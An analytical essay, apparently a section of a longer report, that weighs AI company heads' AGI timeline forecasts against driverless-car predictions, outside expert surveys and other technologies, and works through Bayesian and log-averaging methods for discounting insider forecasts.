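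Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In an October 2024 essay he defined it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a remote worker can, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. Within the same few weeks, probably four days after that submission, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations it would take two, three or "maybe four" years.

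In January 2026, Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" again gave one to two years as the earliest date, Fortune (2026) reported, and he repeated that range in a February interview. Whether his forecast has slipped depends on which end of the range we follow. The earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027 in about fifteen months, a drift rate of roughly 0.8, but the latest date moved earlier, from March 2029 to February 2028. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is modest over a decade, but it is as long as the entire wait he was then forecasting.

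The period Anthropic forecast, late 2026 or early 2027, ends in a few months, and the forecast will probably prove too early. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could "imminently" reach the dramatically accelerated progress due to AI described in its safety policy, according to Europa Press, but also made clear that people were still directing the development of its models. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if this forecast failed.

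### What outside forecasters expected

On the mathematics forecasts that can now be checked, people without a financial stake did much worse than company heads, which is evidence against the view that company heads were merely too optimistic.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

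In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future, had asked about this kind of problem. Its 2,778 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, about 27 years away. It took 3.1 years, a stretch factor of 0.11, so the researchers' forecast was nearly nine times too long. Musk's forecast of driverless Tesla taxis, the worst in the earlier comparison, was wrong by a factor of four.

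Other outsiders made similar mistakes:

| Forecasters | Made | Event | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 8.6% | The same |
| Paul Christiano | 2022 | The same | 8% | The same |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even odds by 2050 | November 2026 |
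| Expert panel | 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | November 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the 2022 tournament and the 2025 panel. Superforecasters are people with excellent records, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the AI experts gave them 24.6%. Christiano, the researcher whose careful, revised forecast for robotaxis was almost exactly right, still underrated another technology.

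These errors are less independent than they look, because the same general improvement in language models raised scores on all four benchmarks. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four. A strict scorer could also object that Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof. That guidance would matter if the question were whether AI could produce the proof alone, but it doesn't come close to explaining a gap of 24 years.

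Outsiders' forecasts were sometimes too early as well. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but none could. They were too optimistic about manual tasks and too pessimistic about mathematics, which suggests that the kind of task affects the error at least as much as the forecaster's finances do.

AI researchers' dates for AGI have been moving earlier. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in 2023 they said 2047. The date moved two years earlier for each year that passed, a drift rate of −2. But in the same 2023 survey, their date for automating every occupation was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so these respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament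 gave even odds of AGI by 2081. They answered before ChatGPT came out, which anyone quoting that figure today should mention.

### Employees, academics and selection

In the self-driving car record, people inside the industry seemed more cautious in private than their companies were in public. AI shows some signs of the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its panel's median expert expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies did. But it found no systematic difference among the panel's computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people working in industry. If a job in the industry strongly distorted people's beliefs, the industry group should have stood out. This is only weak reassurance, because the panel's industry members don't necessarily work at the leading AI companies.

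Employees seem to overrate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It pointed to METR's research on programmers, who in one 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. An internal poll isn't a way to raise money, so this looks like sincere optimism, and employees could carry the same sort of error into their forecasts.

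All these comparisons are hard to interpret because people choose which group they join, partly based on what they already believe about AI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. People who attended conferences on AGI said 2040, and the most-cited AI researchers said 2050. Few of the conferencegoers had much money at stake, but they had gone because they already took AGI seriously.

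Legg is the clearest case. He published his date the year before he co-founded DeepMind, so his stake can't have caused it. The method used for the cars would count the whole 19-year gap between his 2028 and the researchers' 2047 as stake bias. Some of that gap is selection, and some is probably the outsiders' error, given how late their forecasts on mathematics were. Outsiders are selected too. Superforecasters earned the title by predicting things that usually change slowly, such as elections, and the habit of expecting slow change works badly for a technology that is improving quickly.

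A few people know the companies well but have less reason to please investors. In its assessment of the 90% claim, Redwood Research gave a median of about the start of 2032 for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company, and considered a date before 2029 plausible. That median is years later than the companies' goals but decades earlier than the researchers' survey answers.

### Capabilities, use, jobs and revenue

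The record partly supports the common view that insiders understand what AI will be able to do but misjudge how fast the economy will change. Apart from Musk, company heads predicted capabilities correctly or some months too early, and were far closer than most outsiders. They were too early about use outside their own companies, as in the forecasts about the industry's code and Altman's forecast about agents. Hassabis was also too early about medicine. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but a year later his drug company was aiming for the end of 2026.

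The companies' revenue forecasts were too low, contrary to the common view. Early in 2025, press reports put Anthropic's most optimistic projection for 2027 revenue at $34.5 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is an annual rate of about $67 billion, almost double the projection and a year early.

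Anthropic also appears to have met a later forecast, judging by the third-quarter figure. In mid-2026 it told investors that its annualized revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, up from $4 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). The result fits the research on company guidance, which found that businesses about to raise money gave unbiased forecasts.

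Amodei has been more cautious in forecasting revenue than capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that in the February 2026 interview he was confident of the "country of geniuses" within one to two years, but didn't know how many years later "the trillions in revenue" would follow. He gave this as his reason for not buying more computing power, since even a small mistake about timing could ruin the company. Mowshowitz found that by October Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, though it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The commitments are better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than the interview, and they suggest it became much more confident about demand over those eight months.

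Forecasts about jobs remain almost untested. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so nobody can fully judge the warning until 2030. For now, his remarks about Anthropic's own staff don't suggest such losses. He said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs just as many software engineers, and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. He also complained that people thought his forecast about code had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

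## Whether driverless cars are a fair comparison for AGI

People who cite driverless cars against AGI forecasts usually leave most of the argument unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with a stake in driverless cars forecast them too early.
2. They did so for general reasons that had little to do with driving.
3. The same reasons apply to people with a stake in AGI.
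4. So their AGI forecasts are too early by about the same factor.

Companies forecast driverless cars too early, but only some of the reasons clearly apply to other technologies. Executives had shares to sell, and any machine that works well for an hour looks almost finished. Other reasons were specific to cars. A rare mistake can kill somebody, the computer has to fit inside the vehicle, regulators give permission one place at a time, and serving more customers means building more cars.

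Most capability forecasts by the heads of AI companies were at worst some months too early, so the companies' record doesn't suggest that the causes of error in driverless car forecasts have affected them as strongly.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. Ford, BMW and Lyft had a stretch factor of about 1.9 for a service in ten cities. Christiano, who had nothing at stake except his bets, had a factor of at least 1.4 for the same event. The companies' financial stake, and anything else peculiar to them, therefore explains a factor of at most about 1.4 (1.9 divided by 1.4). Christiano's factor reflects how much longer the service took than a careful outsider expected, and outsiders' AGI forecasts may be wrong by a different amount, or even in the other direction.

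### The case for the comparison

#### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the most direct argument in May 2019. He reasoned that an AGI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive, so driving is a very low "lower bound" on human-level intelligence. In replies to readers, he argued more formally that AGI requires everything driving requires and more, so it must take at least as long. He relied on Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years, which was actually a forecast of how long the cars would take to spread, and concluded that even cautious experts were too optimistic about AGI. Eighteen people interviewed for a then-recent book had given an average date of 2099 for AGI, including Brooks, who had said 2200.

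Even without Urmson's figure, the argument is valid for any definition of AGI that includes driving, but it establishes only the order of the two milestones. AGI could follow the first complete driver by a week or by twenty years. If researchers reach AGI by another route, it might learn to drive as one of its first tasks, and the date of the complete driver would then depend on the date of AGI.

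Brooks also assumed that driving is easy compared with other things people do. Christiano doubted this in 2023. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving their surroundings and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Computers often struggle with what people do effortlessly, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Recent events support Christiano. In May 2026, before any car could drive on every road, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry, as Wiblin explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

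#### Reliability and the ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI, but they concluded from it that getting AI to do something reliably is much harder than getting it to do the thing at all. One reason is that driving practice is slow. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, while a car company has to run a fleet for years to meet enough unusual situations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that many other important tasks also involve rare situations and slow feedback.

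Their 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 multiplies ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Their probability | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | Strong in software and mathematics, weak at running a business |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Works best where software can check the answers |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Already much cheaper than people on one set of software tasks |
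| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | The world's AI computing capacity is roughly tripling each year |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% | Open |

Of the steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, the one about cost has held up worst. They gave it a 16% chance because they estimated how much computing a human brain does and expected chips to remain far too inefficient to match it cheaply. Wiblin described a Redwood Research analysis that found AI costs about 3% as much as a person on the software tasks it completes, and that percentage had stayed about the same as the tasks got longer. Nobody knows the cost of work that AI can't yet do, but 16% now looks much too low.

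Raising that step to 95% and leaving the others unchanged increases the total from 0.4% to 2.4%. Treating the first three steps as certain increases it only to about 10%. The remaining doubt comes from robots, chip factories, laws, wars and other disruptions. Much of it is about whether AGI can spread through the economy by 2043 rather than whether anyone can invent it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but believed they had chosen each one fairly. One reader objected that their 60% for algorithms already seemed to include the chance of things going wrong in practice, which later steps counted again. This is a serious problem because counting one obstacle twice can easily halve the final probability.

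#### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a flawless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he explained that he had missed the "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three.

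Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% (one nine) to 99.999% (five nines) takes roughly seven to ten years. Counted in nines, a system that worked 90% of the time in a demonstration was one-fifth done, though someone watching might have thought it was nine-tenths done.

How long a nine takes isn't part of the rule, and it varies a lot between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that Tesla's driving software doubled the time between failures about every 20 months. In software, mathematics and science questions, AI doubled its time horizon every two to six months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, which takes about five and a half years at Tesla's rate but between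 7 and 20 months at the rates in the other fields.

We can use METR's numbers to put a rough price on a nine in software. In its standard curve, the odds of failure rise about 1.8 times whenever a task gets twice as long. For a task that AI now completes half the time, the number of doublings needed to reach a success rate p is

doublings = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ 0.6

| Success rate wanted | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every four months |
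| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.7 | 15 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 46 months |

So each nine takes about the same effort, as Karpathy said, but it takes about 15 months rather than the roughly two years he remembered from Tesla. The wait is probably longer for real work. METR warned that its estimates were noisy, that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, and that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress. An average success rate can also hide tasks that AI never completes. Wiblin reported METR's rule of thumb that when AI succeeds at half of a set of tasks, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

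Karpathy thought that serious software needs nines of reliability as much as driving does, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He expected useful AI agents to take about a decade. Two months later he changed his mind. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, and one finished a job in 30 minutes that would have taken him a weekend.

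Karpathy reasoned partly from his experience with cars, which made him far too pessimistic about coding agents. He could still be right about how hard it is to reach high reliability. Coding agents became useful before they were highly reliable because programmers can check their work before using it, whereas a passenger can't check a car's next turn before the car makes it.

### The case against it

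Christiano argued in 2023 that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, since most minutes are easy but the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Most jobs aren't like that. Software engineers, for example, can write tests and rethink their work, and they seldom have to make a long series of snap judgments. But Christiano accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside, and said he had underestimated it for cars.

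He also noticed that the people he knew who worked on self-driving cars were more doubtful about them than he was, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought his 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 was too low. By transformative AI, he meant AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. The skeptical car engineers turned out to be right about 2023. If the lesson is to trust what insiders believe in private, the record of self-driving cars is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

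That argument has a weakness, because Christiano chose whom to respect, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. His forecast has since moved towards theirs. According to Wiblin, he wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

#### Computers, practice and permission

A car has to react within a fraction of a second, using an onboard computer that doesn't take too much power from the battery. Over ten hours of driving, a 100-watt computer would use one kilowatt-hour, or about 2% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery, while a 1,000-watt computer would use 18%. An AI company can put a much larger model in a data center and run it for hours. Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, guessed that cars run models with only tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Large language models have thousands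 of times as many. Karpathy agreed that this difference was roughly right, but expected response time to matter for office work too once enough people use AI for it.

AI can also practice much faster when a computer can check its answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in March 2026, AI with good supporting software could complete half of certain easily checked programming tasks that would take a person at least a month.

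Many jobs give slower and vaguer feedback, and in those jobs AI looks more like the early driverless cars. Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and usually ordered the food when needed, but it bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, though this proves little by itself because many cafés run by people fail too. In a test called AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

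Success on long programming tasks can hide this weakness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do in that time. The comparison with cars is therefore fairer for managing a café than for proving a theorem, and most occupations probably fall somewhere in between.

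Robotaxi companies also need permission in each place they operate. In August 2026, California's utilities regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. Hubbard found that the area covered by the company's filings grew from 5 counties to 18, though Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually. By contrast, an AI company can release a model in most of the world on the same day. Some professions require a license, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that AI can start in jobs that don't, and that success there can win over regulators elsewhere.

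#### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI models can help researchers build their successors, and if that help is large, AGI could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. The development of self-driving cars had no similar feedback, because a better robotaxi doesn't help engineers design the next one.

It is hard to say how much AI will speed up AI research. Wiblin set out the skeptics' case, which is mainly that researchers need computer chips to run experiments, and extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Problems may also get harder as the easy ones run out. One researcher told him that work which took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. Wiblin thought that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its research might go only twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast.

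The evidence from 2026 is mixed. With its Mythos model, Anthropic made about six months' progress in three months, by its own index. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos. Wiblin suspected that the jump came mostly from training a much larger model.

### Capability and deployment

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting how widely people will use it. Arguments about AGI often mix the two because definitions of AGI mix them. However, the Anthropic submission quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" by its abilities, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI the same way. A system that met either definition could exist in one data center before the public had heard of it.

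| Definition | What has to happen | Does it require wide use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research, quoting Anthropic | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | No |
| AI Futures Project | AI equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| OpenAI | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No, though it would be hard to prove without wide use |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI has the economic impact of cheap simulated experts | Probably |
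| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less | Yes |

With cars, deployment came long after capability. Waymo opened its service to everyone in a tenth city nine years after it first ran cars without a safety driver, so Brin's 2012 forecast has a stretch factor of 1.0 for the earlier event and 2.8 for the later one. Applying 2.8 to Anthropic's date for powerful AI would be a mistake, because Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is closer to the first car with an empty driver's seat than to a service in ten cities.

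Even for cars, the later steps are getting faster. In Phoenix, Waymo took eleven months to go from driverless rides for selected people to rides for everyone. In San Diego and Tampa, the same step took six weeks in the fall of 2026, judging by the dates Compton and Waymo gave. In San Antonio it took nearly eight months, though, so the speed still varies by city.

AI will probably spread faster than robotaxis did. Patel pointed out that serving another user costs an AI company far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he expected AI to meet its own versions of the lawyers, insurers and protesters who slowed robotaxis. (People in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the hood stops a driverless car.)

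AI's capabilities could also advance far ahead of its use. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that AI smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90% of office jobs. The blog also predicts that the earlier AI will take longer than that to spread, so many offices would probably still be adopting it when the smarter AI arrived.

### Other technologies to compare

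Driverless cars are only one possible reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Other technologies give very different answers:

| Technology | Forecast | What happened | Stretch factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human genome | The public project, begun in 1990, would take 15 years | Finished in 2003, except for about 8% that took until 2022 | 0.8, or 2.1 with the last 8% |
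| Fusion | In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha expected controlled fusion energy within 20 years | An experiment in Britain released some in 1991; no fusion plant supplies a grid | 1.8, or at least 3.6 for a power plant |
| Machine translation | In 1954 its developers said three to five years | Rough translation on the web in 1997, much more fluent translation in 2016 | About 9 to 13, counted from the five-year limit |

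Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add two cases from AI. The OpenWorm project tried to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons, and its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. In 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals still employ radiologists, but that is a poor test of his forecast, which was about how well AI could read scans, only part of a radiologist's job.

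The genome project finished early because its scientists already had a method and mostly needed to make it cheaper and use it more. Fusion researchers and early machine translation researchers still had to find methods that worked. AGI could resemble either case. Wiblin attributed the sudden improvement in coding agents to more computing power and more of the same kind of training, which suggests AI is like the genome project. But he also listed abilities that current methods may not produce, such as learning from very few examples and having original insights. If AGI needs those, it may be more like fusion. People who pick a reference class have usually already decided whether current methods are enough, so the stretch factor they take from it reflects that decision.

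### What carries over from cars

The long gap between a first success and dependable service in many places is the part of the driverless car record that applies best to AGI. AI already shows signs of the same gap, since company heads have forecast its capabilities more accurately than its use outside their own companies. Unusual situations, cautious customers and the need for legal permission slow down most technologies that have to work in the real world, so the gap should matter for AI forecasts about jobs or the economy, and much less for forecasts about what a model can do in a laboratory.

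The comparison works less well for the forecasters' habits. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader cited Musk's yearly promises of full autonomy as a reason to distrust technology executives in general. Musk's dates for AI have slipped as well, so his record with cars is a good reason to distrust his AGI forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to distrust those of Hassabis or Legg, whose dates have hardly moved in more than a decade.

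## Calculating a discount: two worked examples

A reader who distrusts Musk's dates more than Hassabis's still has to decide what date to expect instead. The calculation has six steps:

1. Fix the event. Write down what the AI must be able to do and who will judge, and set aside forecasts of anything else.
2. Take a starting estimate for that event from outside forecasters.
3. Correct the insider's date for stake bias.
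4. Decide how much weight the corrected date deserves, given how reliable it is likely to be.
5. Combine it with the starting estimate.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.

Medical statisticians follow similar steps when they combine studies of uneven quality. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) pointed out that if we knew the size of a study's bias, we could shift its result by that amount. We usually have to guess the size, so we should also widen the result's range. They tried this on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, only one of which was a randomized trial. The adjustment moved the combined estimate by about 10%, making the treatment look more effective. It had a larger effect on the uncertainty, nearly tripling the variance, which makes the range about 1.7 times as wide.

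*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* also describes subtracting the best guess at the bias first, then giving less weight to the studies whose bias is most uncertain. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) similarly recommends removing bias from human forecasts before combining them.

### Choosing the starting estimate

The starting estimate is hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually precisely. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

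Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Another figure from the same panel, 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, not the probability of that scenario. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. It first reported the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress and changed its wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel. A panelist could expect exactly 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be certain that most would not.

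Other forecasters outside the AI companies expect AGI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their definition requires more skill than the panel's, because the AI must beat top experts at virtually everything. They wrote six months after the panel answered, and their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. These forecasters aren't raising money for an AI company, but they want the companies to pause, and their reputations are tied to *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress.

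Even forecasters who only want a good score have a reason to name early dates. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied Metaculus, where forecasters earn points when a question is settled. If an event could happen at any time, an early occurrence also brings the points early, so an impatient forecaster cares more about having been right in that case. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of an event, half of it in the near future, and values early points 50% more than late ones. Under one standard scoring rule, this forecaster's best report is

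(0.20 + 0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 24%

The data fit this explanation. When Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to something with a scheduled date, such as an election result, it happened 23.2% of the time. When they gave 25% to something that, like AGI, could happen on any day before a deadline, it happened 17.1% of the time. But only 3% of the forecasts in this second group were about AI, and outsiders have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. It would therefore be rash to lower every outside forecast of AGI by a third.

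Outsiders' estimates of the time until AGI therefore range from about one year to more than 20. The examples below start with two imaginary groups of outsiders. One gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and the other expects AGI in 12 years.

### Yes or no by 2030

Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI will arrive by 2030. To get the likelihood ratio, we need to guess how probable this statement would be if it were true and if it were false. Then

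new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. A promoter might say "by 2030" with probability 95% if that were true and 80% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, so the forecast raises the odds to 0.30 and the probability to about 23%.

A more careful speaker might have an 80% chance of announcing an early date if it were true and only a 30% chance if it were false. The ratio is then 2.67, which raises the odds to 0.67 and doubles the probability to 40%. The careful speaker is less likely than the promoter to announce a true early date, but their announcement is much stronger evidence because they are much less likely to announce a false one.

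If a speaker would say "by 2030" whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. A listener who lowers it to 10% because the speaker is selling something is making a mistake, because a drop would require the speaker to be more likely to predict early AGI when it is not coming than when it is. That could happen, for instance if a company talks up AGI to distract investors from disappointing research, but the listener would need separate evidence for it.

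We learn more when the promoter doesn't say "by 2030". The chance of that is 5% if the forecast is true and 20% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so it cuts the probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to about 6%. Bad news from company managers was more credible than good news for the same reason.

The most important probability is how often the speaker predicts an early date that turns out to be wrong, which we can roughly estimate from a long record. For Musk's yearly promises of full autonomy, it was close to 100%. Most heads of AI companies haven't had enough forecasts come due for us to estimate it, and the 80% and 30% above are guesses.

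An insider may also give a probability instead of a plain "yes". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) accounts for each expert's bias and accuracy and for the dependence between experts. It arrives at a weighted logarithmic pool, which for a yes-or-no question is a weighted average of the log odds. If outsiders say 20% and an insider's bias-corrected probability is 60%, equal weights give odds of √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, or a probability of about 38%.

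### From three years to eight and a half

Now suppose that outsiders expect AGI in 12 years and an insider says three. If we think the stake halved the insider's date, we apply a stretch factor of 2 and get six years. We then average the logarithms of the two waits, which is the same as multiplying the waits and taking the square root:

√(12 × 6) = 8.5 years

With December 2026 as the starting point, the insider's date is the end of 2029, the outsiders' date is the end of 2038, and the combined estimate is mid-2035.

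Turner and colleagues' simplest method treats biases as adding, but a stretch factor multiplies, so we take logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. An ordinary average of 12 and 6 gives nine years, which isn't very different here, but ordinary averages let the longest forecast dominate. If one outsider says 100 years and another says 4, the ordinary average is 52 years, while the average on logarithms is 20.

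With other weights, the formula is

combined wait = (outsiders' wait)^(1 − w) × (insider's wait × stretch factor)^w

where w is the insider's share of the weight.

| Weight on the insider | Stretch factor 1.3 | Stretch factor 2 | Stretch factor 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9.1 years | 10.1 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 6.8 years | 8.5 years | 12 years |
| 75% | 5.2 years | 7.1 years | 12 years |

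With a stretch factor of 4, the insider's three years become 12, the same as the outsiders' forecast, so the weights make no difference. With a factor of 6, the three years become 18 and the combined estimate with equal weights is 14.7 years, so hearing someone predict AGI in three years makes us expect it later than if they had said nothing. A worthless forecast should get no weight, which would leave the estimate at 12 years, so a correction that moves an early forecast past the outsiders' date is usually too large.

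One way to set the weights is by the size of each side's likely error. If the outsiders are typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the insider, after correction, by a factor of 3, standard statistical weights are proportional to 1 ÷ (ln 2)² and 1 ÷ (ln 3)². The insider then gets about 28% of the weight, and the combined wait is 9.9 years. But nobody has measured these errors for AGI. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods, such as assuming everyone is equally skilled, have worked well when there is little history, perhaps because estimating skill introduces its own errors. That is a reasonable case for equal weights as a default.

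Every input in these examples is illustrative, but the evidence limits some of them more than others:

| Input | Values used | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders' wait | 12 years | Anything from about 1 year to more than 20 |
| Insider's wait | 3 years | The speaker's own words, if the event is clear |
| Stretch factor | 1.3, 2 and 4 | 1.3 to a little over 2 for the stake in cars |
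| Weight on the insider | 25%, 50% and 75% | Almost nothing |
| Chance of saying "by 2030" if it is false | 80% and 30% | The speaker's record, if it is long enough |

The factor of 4 comes from Musk's 2019 forecast of driverless taxis and measures his whole error, including the part that outsiders shared. The heads of AI companies have done better recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that events the heads had predicted within six months took six to 18 months. That is a stretch factor of 1 to 3, but those forecasts covered only a few months, and the same factor may not apply to forecasts covering years.

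The outsiders' estimate affects the answer more than the stretch factor does. If the two estimates are weighted equally and the insider's is six years, the combined wait is 12 years when outsiders expect AGI in 24 years and 2.4 years when they expect it in one. This is a fivefold difference, whereas raising the stretch factor from 1.3 to 4 less than doubles the wait. People argue far more about how much to distrust company heads than about which outsiders to start from, which is probably a mistake.

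### Common mistakes

#### Counting the same optimism twice

Once we have doubled the insider's date to correct for the stake, we should lower the insider's weight only if we doubt the size of the correction or have other reasons to think the insider unreliable. Cutting the weight to 25% because of the stake would count the stake twice, and in the example would give 10.1 years instead of 8.5.

Less obviously, adding an insider's interview to the outsiders' estimates can also count it twice. Panelists read the same interviews as everyone else, so their estimates may already include what company heads have said, discounted by as much as each panelist thought right. An insider's forecast should move the estimate only if it came after the outsiders answered, or if there is some reason to think they missed it.

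#### Treating several company heads as independent

The heads of AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers, watch the same trends and need money from many of the same investors, so their forecasts are not independent. If five of the careful speakers described above all said "by 2030" and we treated them as independent anyway, we would multiply the odds by 2.67 five times and raise the probability from 20% to 97%.

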